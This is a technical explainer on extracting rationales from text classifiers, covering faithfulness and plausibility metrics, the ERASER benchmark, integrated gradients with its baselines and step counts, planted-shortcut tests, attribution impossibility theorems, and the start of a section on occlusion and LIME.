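# Extracting rationales from language models: attribution algorithms, select-predict pipelines and the heuristics they rely on

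## What an extracted rationale is and the three requirements it should meet

An extractive rationale, also called a highlight, is a set of words in an input text that a method selects as the reason for a language model's prediction. When a model labels a film review as positive, for example, the rationale might be "superb" and "wonderful". An extractive rationale contains only words from the input, unlike an explanation that a model writes in its own sentences.

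People want highlights because neural language models mix information from every word with information from the others before making a prediction, which makes it hard to tell which words mattered. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes three uses for highlights. Someone who wants to dispute a decision can point to a word that the model wrongly ignored. A developer can separate errors where the model relied on the wrong words from errors where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A user who does not know the correct answer can compare the highlight with their own idea of what matters and adjust their trust in the model. These uses all require that the highlighted words really mattered to the prediction.

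The term "rationale" comes from older work in which human annotators marked the passages that justified their labels. Researchers still use it, though Jacovi and Goldberg would rather drop it because it attributes a human intention to the selection of words.

### From scores to a highlight

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text classifier assigns the sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative. It computes a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The task model is the classifier whose prediction needs explaining. Below, p(x) is the probability that the task model gives to its predicted class when its input is x.

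Most methods first give every token an importance score, a number for how strongly that token influenced the prediction. They then use a rule to decide from the scores which tokens to include in the highlight. Under top-k% selection, the highlight is the k per cent of tokens with the highest scores. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, call this the most common rule in the literature. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tried both this rule and an alternative that selects the contiguous span of a set length with the highest total score.

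The two rules can select different words from the same scores. Suppose the input is the ten-word review "Superb acting and a wonderful script made the evening fly", with one token per word. (The review and all its numbers, here and below, are invented.) A method scores "superb" at 0.40, "wonderful" at 0.38, "fly" at 0.10, "acting" at 0.08, "script" at 0.06 and every other word below 0.05. Top-20% selection keeps "superb" and "wonderful". The best two-word span is "superb acting", with a total of 0.48, so the highlight omits "wonderful" even though it has the second-highest score.

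The task model doesn't determine which of these highlights is right. A person chose both the rule and k. These choices are heuristics, which here means design decisions that someone fixed by hand but could instead have made by optimising for the qualities wanted in the rationale. The length of the highlight is one example. Chrysostomou's Sheffield doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, describes finding the right length as still an open problem.

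### Two families of methods

Attribution algorithms apply a fixed formula to a trained task model. Some formulas use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the class probability changes as the numbers representing a token change. Others remove or alter tokens and record how the probability changes. Neither kind needs training or changes the task model. They can be slow, since a method that removes tokens one at a time typically has to run the model once per token. The formula also has no adjustable parameters, so it can't be trained to produce better highlights.

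A select-predict pipeline is a model with two parts. The selector picks words from the input as the highlight, and the predictor gives the answer from those words alone. The highlight is therefore all the text the predictor received, however complex the predictor is. But the predictor can't use the rest of the text, and the two parts are awkward to train together, because picking a word is all-or-nothing and the usual training methods for neural networks need quantities that vary smoothly.

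### Faithfulness, plausibility and task performance

The standard account of what makes a rationale good comes from an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It distinguishes two qualities that earlier authors had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

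Their example of why the difference matters is a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Suppose the prediction was based on the defendant's neighbourhood, but the highlight shows the previous convictions. The judge finds the highlight reasonable and relies on it, whereas an implausible one would have aroused suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A highlight can also be faithful but implausible. If a classifier has learned to treat semicolons as a sign of a good review, a faithful highlight consists of semicolons, which readers will find absurd.

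Checking whether explanations help people does not test whether they are faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better at their task, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its predictions.

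They conclude from this that people's opinions of a highlight should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked well enough to judge would not need the highlight. Human gold labels should be left out too, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. They also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful", and the measures now in use are graded. An explanation only approximates the model, so it must lose something, and a critic can always find a counterexample.

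Task performance, the third requirement, is the accuracy or F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of the model or pipeline on its task. A pipeline that hides most of the text can lower it, and so can additional training aimed at better rationales. An attribution algorithm applied after training cannot, because it does not change the model.

### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

The two most common measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each compares the task model's probability on the full input x with its probability on a changed input. With r for the highlighted tokens, the definitions are:

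comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

In all four terms, p is the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full input. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower this probability a lot, so higher comprehensiveness is better. If they were enough for the prediction, keeping only them should lower it very little, so lower sufficiency is better, despite the name. Either score is negative when the changed input makes the model more confident in that class than the full input did.

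Suppose the classifier gives a 0.95 probability that the review above is positive. The table compares a highlight containing only "superb" with one containing both adjectives.

| Highlight | p without the highlight | Comprehensiveness | p with only the highlight | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.93 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.50 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |

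The two highlights have similar sufficiency, since either one is nearly enough to produce the prediction, but they differ sharply in comprehensiveness. Removing only "superb" barely lowers the probability of the prediction, because "wonderful" still supports the same answer. The probability falls to an even chance only when both words are removed. A researcher who measured only sufficiency would have little reason to prefer the two-word highlight.

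Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat-maps over the input, and the removal tests for them, rely on the assumption that different parts of a text contribute independently of each other. In the example, "superb" and "wonderful" do not, because each can substitute for the other. Removing words also produces text that may be unlike any in the model's training data, so part of any change in probability may occur because the input is unusual.

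Both formulas need a specific highlight, so the result depends on k. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) offers two ways to handle this. The first sets k, for each dataset, to the average length of the human rationales. This is convenient, but it makes a measure that is supposed to concern only the model depend on how much text people highlight. The second computes the measures for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averages the results. For the ten-word review, averaging over just the top 10 and top 20 per cent gives a comprehensiveness of 0.235 and a sufficiency of 0.03.

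### Measuring plausibility against human highlights

Plausibility is a matter of human judgement, and the direct way to measure it is to ask people whether a highlight convinces them. That is expensive, so most studies compare highlights with a gold rationale, the set of words that human annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that are also in the gold rationale, and recall is the share of gold tokens that the highlight contains. Token F1 combines them:

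token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators marked four words of the review, "superb", "acting", "wonderful" and "script". The highlight "superb, wonderful" then has a precision of 2/2 = 1 and a recall of 2/4 = 0.5, which gives a token F1 of 0.67. The contiguous highlight "superb acting" has the same F1, but removing it leaves "wonderful" in the text, so its comprehensiveness would presumably be close to the 0.02 of "superb" alone. Two highlights can therefore match human annotations equally well and have very different faithfulness scores.

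Methods that give scores can be evaluated without choosing k by using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Lowering the threshold step by step adds tokens to the highlight, and plotting precision against recall at each step gives the curve. An area of 1 means that every gold token scored above every non-gold token. The scores above rank the words "superb", "wonderful", "fly", "acting", "script". Precision as each gold word enters is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. Averaging these values, a common way of computing the area, gives 0.89. The area is below 1 only because "fly", which is not a gold word, ranks above "acting" and "script".

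Chan and colleagues note that a gold rationale justifies the correct label. When the task model predicts a different label, comparing the extracted rationale with the gold one means comparing reasons for two different answers.

### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung and colleagues made these measures standard by publishing them together with data in a common format. Their benchmark, ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), combines seven English datasets in which people marked supporting words or passages. The texts range from sentence pairs of 16 tokens to medical articles of almost 5,000. In the table, human agreement is Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly.

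| Dataset | Task | Instances | Average tokens | Share of text in gold rationale (training set) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% | no figure |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 10,661 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
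| MultiRC | questions that need several sentences | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | multiple-choice common sense | 10,917 | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 568,939 | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Gold rationales depend on the instructions annotators received. In the validation set of Movie Reviews, the original annotators had marked 7.5 per cent of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in 50 reviews, they marked 19.1 per cent. A highlight that seems too long compared with the original annotations may therefore be about the right length when all the supporting evidence is counted.

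Their baseline results include a case where the more plausible method was the less faithful one. For each dataset, they took a single classifier and scored its tokens by several methods, including attention and LIME. Attention scores are the weights with which a network mixes information from different positions. LIME is an attribution algorithm that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. On Movie Reviews, with a classifier built on the 2018 language model BERT, attention agreed better with the human highlights (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME). LIME had better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129) and slightly better sufficiency (0.093 against 0.097, where lower is better). Both methods did better than random scores, which reached 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, so both had found tokens that mattered to the classifier.

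The more faithful method is sometimes, but not always, the one that agrees better with people. LIME beat attention on both faithfulness measures in all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with people in five of them. In the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME was better on every measure.

A more recent study found that they moved in opposite directions within a single model. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to give a label, copy out the input words that supported it, and write a short explanation. The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and they varied only whether the explanation had to be in that language or in English. On Hindi e-SNLI, the words Qwen copied out agreed better with the human highlights under the English instruction, with a token F1 of 0.467 against 0.417. Yet masking those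 words changed the label in only 46 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent under the Hindi instruction. Accuracy was almost the same under both instructions (0.806 against 0.811).

One sentence pair illustrates these numbers. The premise was that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the hypothesis was that she used the umbrella because of the rain. When the model had to explain its label in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the taking of the umbrella, and masking these phrases changed the label from entailment to neutral. In English it cited only the rain, and the label stayed the same when that phrase was masked.

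Masking the cited words had less effect under the English instruction in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while agreement with people rose in 16 of them. Sufficiency also rose in all 24. Banerjee and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the cited words alone preserve the label, so higher is better, and the rise would usually count in favour of the English condition. They interpret higher sufficiency combined with lower comprehensiveness as a sign that the cited words work as a neat summary but did not drive the prediction. That interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the case for lower faithfulness rest mainly on comprehensiveness.

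### What the measures leave open

DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question, but researchers have gone on to use their measures on much larger models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both to the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses them, alongside two other tests, on six large language models. A good score is evidence of faithfulness but well short of proof, for two reasons. First, the tests can disagree. According to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that do best on a count of how many tokens must be removed before the prediction flips may do worst on sufficiency. Second, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) warns that training a system directly on the measures can yield near-optimal scores without making its rationales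 more faithful.

ERASER does not apply these tests to select-predict pipelines. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the pipelines as inherently faithful, because it is known which words the predictor received, and reported only their task performance and how well their rationales agreed with people's. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this kind of exemption, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any other.

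Chan and colleagues go further and argue that the heuristics in attribution algorithms and select-predict pipelines prevent them from meeting all three requirements at once. A fixed scoring formula cannot learn what people find convincing, and a predictor that sees only a fragment of the text tends to lose accuracy. Chan and colleagues are arguing for their own rival method, so their claim is worth checking against each existing method by identifying which choice its designers fixed by hand and whether that choice reduces faithfulness, plausibility or task performance.

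## Integrated gradients: scoring words by the model's derivatives

Gradient methods score a word by how much the task model's output changes in response to small changes in the word. Integrated gradients, the most thoroughly argued for of these methods, adds up these effects along a path from an empty input to the real one. The formula has attractive mathematical properties, but users must make several choices themselves before it produces a highlight, and experiments suggest that those choices can matter as much as the formula.

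### The gradient of a class probability

A neural language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token. In BERT Base, the list has 768 entries. Everything after this step is arithmetic, so the class probability p is a function of all the embedding entries in the input. We can therefore differentiate p with respect to these entries, which we can't do with the words themselves because they aren't numbers.

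The partial derivative of p with respect to one entry of a token's embedding is the rate at which p changes when that entry changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The token's gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each entry. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients of all the tokens in a single backward pass, which takes much less computation than removing words one at a time.

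A highlight needs one score per token, so each token's 768 derivatives have to be pooled into one number. Plain gradient methods use only the derivatives, taking their L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) or mean. Input-times-gradient multiplies each derivative by the matching embedding entry and adds up the products. The idea comes from linear models, where the output is a weighted sum and each feature contributes exactly its weight times its value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats a deep network's gradients as the natural counterpart of a linear model's weights.

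These recipes can disagree completely. The table gives two words of the film review invented embeddings with two entries each.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| fly | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both norms rank "fly" above "superb". The mean gives "fly" a score of zero because its two derivatives cancel, and input-times-gradient counts the word as evidence against the prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows that these methods also give conflicting scores for a real BERT sentiment classifier. In one sentence, the token "eastwood" had the highest score under the L2 norm, the lowest under input-times-gradient and a middling one under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected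 that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

### Where the gradient vanishes

A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and there the output may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. The method gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

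Something similar can easily happen in text. In the invented review, removing "superb" barely lowered the probability from 0.95 because "wonderful" was still there. When two strong cues are present, the probability can't rise much further, so its gradient with respect to either word may be close to zero even though the prediction depends on the two words together.

DeepLIFT, an earlier method, deals with flat regions by taking one large step instead of an infinitesimal one. It compares the input with a reference input and works backwards through the network layer by layer, using ratios of finite differences where backpropagation uses derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such ratios do not in general obey the chain rule, which keeps the result of backpropagation from depending on how the network arranges its intermediate layers. They constructed two small networks that give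 the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's scores for the two input variables differed between the networks.

### From a point to a path

Integrated gradients uses the model's true derivatives, collected over a range of inputs. Let x be the list of all embedding entries in the text, and let x′ be the corresponding list for a baseline, an input meant to contain no information. The straight line from x′ to x consists of the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

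At any point on the line, the rate at which p changes as α grows is the sum, over all entries i, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative of p with respect to entry i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, p(x) − p(x′). The sum splits into one term for each entry, and that term is the entry's integrated gradient:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the one-variable function with baseline 0 and input 2, the path consists of the points 2α. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

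No one can solve the integral exactly for a real language model. In practice a program computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂p(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This version puts each point at the right-hand end of its step. With m = 3, the one-variable example has points at 0.67, 1.33 and 2, where the derivatives are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, so the score is 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67, a third short of the true value. The score rises to 0.8 with five steps and 0.98 with 51.

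With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to input-times-gradient, which is therefore the crudest version of integrated gradients. It gives 0 in the example.

A word's score is the sum of the integrated gradients of its embedding entries. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required. It identified sensible triggers, such as "how many" for questions with a numeric answer. It also showed that the network wrongly treated "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, as evidence that the answer was yes or no.

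### What the properties guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they distrusted experiments. Every test they could think of, including altering the highest-scoring parts of an input and measuring how far the output fell, could not separate errors caused by the unnatural altered input, the model and the attribution method. They instead listed properties that any good method should have and looked for methods that have them.

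Completeness means that the scores add up to p(x) − p(x′). Exact integrated gradients satisfy this by the derivation above. If the review has a probability of 0.95 and the baseline has 0.50, the scores of all the words total 0.45. Sensitivity is the weaker requirement that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Completeness implies sensitivity because the one feature that differs receives the whole difference in output. Plain gradients fail sensitivity on the one-variable function.

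Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the requirement on the grounds that scores that depend on the implementation may carry information about the architecture instead of the features.

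The last two axioms require that a feature score zero if the function does not depend on it, and that scores be linear, so that if one model's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. A path method integrates gradients along a path, not necessarily straight, from baseline to input. The economist Eric Friedman proved, in work on sharing a project's cost among its users, that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy these two axioms together with completeness and implementation invariance.

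The choice of path can reverse the scores. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight-line path gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is always smaller along that path. A path that raises the first number to 1 before raising the second gives the opposite scores, because the output stays at 0 until the second number rises. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, since each adds up to the total change in the output.

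Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both input and baseline, they should have equal scores, and only the straight path guarantees this. The argument is sound for path methods, but methods that average over several paths can be symmetric too. One such method, Shapley values, gives each number in the example a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either this answer or that of integrated gradients seems somewhat subjective.

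### Choosing a baseline and a path

The axioms do not determine the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that conveys a complete absence of signal and gives an output near zero. For images they use a black picture. For text they use embeddings filled with zeros, because they reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. No actual text has all-zero embeddings, however. Others have used the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token for padding, an unknown word or a masked word.

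For a classifier with two classes, the two recommendations conflict. An input with no evidence either way should have a probability of about 0.5. A near-zero probability of "positive" means that the model treats the input as strong evidence of "negative", so the scores compare the review with a bad one rather than an empty one. Some users instead differentiate the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. In a classifier with a single logit, a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so a neutral baseline can also have a near-zero output.

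One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary baseline is to average over possible replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its average probability when one prompt token is replaced by each token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that replacement in that position. This method doesn't use gradients, so it is an alternative to integrated gradients.

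The midpoint of the path from a zero vector to the embedding of "superb" usually matches no word, whereas the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph. Applied to language, integrated gradients therefore depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs it never met in training. In 2021 Sanyal and Ren proposed a discretised version for language models, whose path runs through points close to the embeddings of real words. This remedy is sensible, but it gives up the symmetry argument for the straight line and requires a new hand-made rule for picking the intermediate words.

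### How many steps are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the scores within 5 per cent of p(x) − p(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps in a 2022 experiment on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used BigBird-Base, a relative of BERT that accepts long inputs. They averaged the faithfulness measures over five highlight lengths and all results over three training runs. The completeness gap in the table is the difference between the total of the scores and the change in output they should add up to.

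| Steps | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Completeness gap | Time per sentence (3 steps = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.499 | 8.07 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 0.494 | 6.83 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.559 | 6.55 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.265 | 0.199 | 0.577 | 2.89 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.271 | 0.197 | 0.583 | 2.01 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.278 | 0.195 | 0.586 | 0.74 | 237 |

Going from 3 to 50 steps more than doubles comprehensiveness. Going from 50 to 1,000 takes about 20 times as long and adds only 0.013, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (0.017). Agreement with human highlights follows the same pattern. The completeness gap is still shrinking at 1,000 steps, but a highlight depends only on which tokens rank highest, and that ranking can settle long before the scores add up correctly. On this dataset, 50 steps looks like enough for someone who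 only wants a highlight.

The step count can also change which method appears better. On the same task models, the plain gradient reached a comprehensiveness of 0.142, higher than integrated gradients with 3 steps but far lower than with 50. Input-times-gradient (0.078) and DeepLIFT (0.085) did worse than either. Chan and colleagues used a weak, 3-step version of integrated gradients in their main comparison because 50 steps would have been too slow for the methods that compute integrated gradients throughout training.

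### Pooling, sign and the planted-shortcut test

Comprehensiveness can't show which pooling rule is right, because deleting words gives the model unnatural text. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose important words they knew in advance. They added a shortcut to the training data, a rule linking certain made-up tokens to the label, and checked whether each attribution method ranked those tokens highest.

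They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if a second special token also appears. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The multi-token rules resemble shortcuts that real classifiers learn. BERT models trained on film reviews, for instance, rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone means little.

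To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues copied examples from a real dataset, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These additions made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the presence of a special token would not mark an example as synthetic. They used short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, which gave nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, on each combination.

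The models learned the shortcuts. They classified at least 99.7 per cent of the synthetic test examples correctly, while models that had seen only the original data scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Only the planted tokens could explain the difference, so a faithful method has to find them. Accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 0.6 points on average, which suggests that the models still learned the ordinary task.

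The table shows precision, the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. Each cell gives the average over the nine combinations (calculated from the published figures), with the lowest and highest in brackets. The integrated-gradients rows use 100 steps and the logit. The special-token baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
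|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |

The choice of pooling matters a great deal for BERT. The top two rows use the same derivatives, but taking the norm instead of the mean raises the average precision from 0.42 to 0.98. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group recovered only 12 to 13 per cent of single-token shortcuts in SST2 using mean-pooled gradients and mean-pooled integrated gradients.

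The best method for BERT does poorly on the LSTM, where it usually finds just one of two planted tokens. Input-times-gradient shows the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. A ranking of attribution methods on one architecture may not hold for another.

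Precision also depends heavily on the baseline. On SST2 with a single planted token, integrated gradients for BERT had a precision of 0.29 with the zero baseline, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. But with the padding token, precision fell to 0.14 when the order of two tokens determined the label. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit barely affected the simpler gradient methods, but on the toxicity data it cut the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27 for a single token.

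With the zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT as input-times-gradient, even with 1,000 steps. This may be because BERT first rescales the embeddings to a standard size. Shrinking them all towards zero would then change little of what the later layers receive, and the extra points on the path would add no information. If so, the recommended baseline for text removes most of the benefit of integrating when the model is BERT.

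Some failures don't show up in precision alone. Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far down the ranking one must read to find every planted token. In the long film reviews with two planted tokens that matter only in combination, the L2 norm placed both in the top 2 on average. Integrated gradients with the mask baseline had a precision of 0.62, but finding both tokens meant reading 110 tokens down the ranking, because it tended to put one at the top and the other far below. A developer looking only at the top few tokens would see half of the rule and might well misread it.

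The remaining choice is whether to keep the score's sign. A norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. Some researchers therefore considered the L2 norm unsuitable for finding shortcuts, but it turned out to be the best option for BERT. Signed scores carry more information, but researchers must decide how to treat negative values. Selecting the top k% of words by signed score leaves "dull" out of the highlight for a positive review, however strongly the word affected the probability, while selecting by absolute value mixes reasons for the prediction with reasons against it.

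This test has a firmer basis than most, but it covers a narrow case, because the planted tokens alone decide the label, whereas in ordinary text many words contribute a little. It also used only English texts with two classes, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, the results raise a problem for the axiomatic approach. The plain gradient violates sensitivity and completeness, yet with the right pooling it beat integrated gradients on BERT in eight of the nine combinations and matched it in the ninth.

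### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any attribution method satisfying the axioms of completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) both satisfy these axioms. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It applies to describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding features on which it wrongly relies and working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

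The one-variable function illustrates how this can happen, though it is not their proof. With baseline 0 and input 2, the integrated gradient of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1. The function g(x) = x/2 also rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so by completeness its score is 1 too. But reducing x slightly from 2 lowers g and leaves f unchanged. A third function could rise from 0 to above 1 and fall back to 1 at x = 2, so that the same reduction would raise its output. All three have a score of 1, so you can't tell from the score what a small change to the input would do.

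The theorems show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. They are consistent with the earlier LSTM results, which are well above chance. They also apply only to methods that are both complete and linear. The L2 norm of the gradient, for example, is not complete, so the theorems don't apply to it, but this is no evidence that it is reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once you specify exactly what you want to know about the model, simply running it many times may answer the question better than a complex attribution method. To find out whether a prediction would change without the highlighted words, for example, you can delete them and rerun the model, as the comprehensiveness metric does. This check doesn't determine which of the many possible sets of words to try, and attribution scores may still be useful for suggesting candidates.

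According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. The proof uses the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. One training run might produce a classifier that relies on the first word, and another run one that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both classifiers must then be wrong about at least one of them. This is a problem for explanations meant to survive retraining, but less so for highlights that only have to describe a single trained model.

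### No effect on accuracy, and nothing to train

Integrated gradients, like any method applied to a finished model, does not change task performance. In the step-count experiment, the task model's accuracy was 93.81 per cent at every step count, and also with the plain gradient, input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT.

Integrated gradients can't learn from gold rationales to give more plausible scores, because its formula has no trainable parameters. Chan and colleagues point out that even training a task model on objectives that involve its attribution scores changes only the model, not the scoring rule. Human highlights could be used to choose the baseline, step count and pooling rule, but the options are few, and the setting that agrees best with people may not be the one that best reflects the model. In the step-count experiment, agreement with people and faithfulness to the model happened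 to improve together, but agreement levelled off at an AUPRC of about 0.59.

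## Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values: scoring words by removing them

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered to a prediction is to remove it and run the model again. Methods that do this need only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so they work on any classifier. Leave-one-out occlusion removes one word at a time. LIME removes random groups of words and fits a simple model to the results, and Shapley values average a word's effect over every possible group of other words. Their shared weakness is that they explain a prediction on normal text by the model's behaviour on text with words missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

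### Leave-one-out occlusion

A word's leave-one-out score is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only that word is missing:

score(i) = p(x) − p(x without word i)

A program runs the model on the full text, then once more for each word with only that word removed. A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. Each word's score equals the comprehensiveness of a highlight that contains only that word.

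In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) avoid the n runs by scoring words with input times gradient. In their experiments, this method removed the same words as the full procedure.

In the invented film review, removing "superb" lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, and we can suppose removing "wonderful" does the same. Leave-one-out therefore gives each word a score of 0.02. But removing both words lowers the probability by 0.45, to 0.50, more than ten times the sum of their scores.

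### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input by a simpler model that people can read. It first appeared in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). On text it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the original prediction.
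3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that estimates the probability from the words present in each copy.
5. Use each word's coefficient in the linear model as its score.

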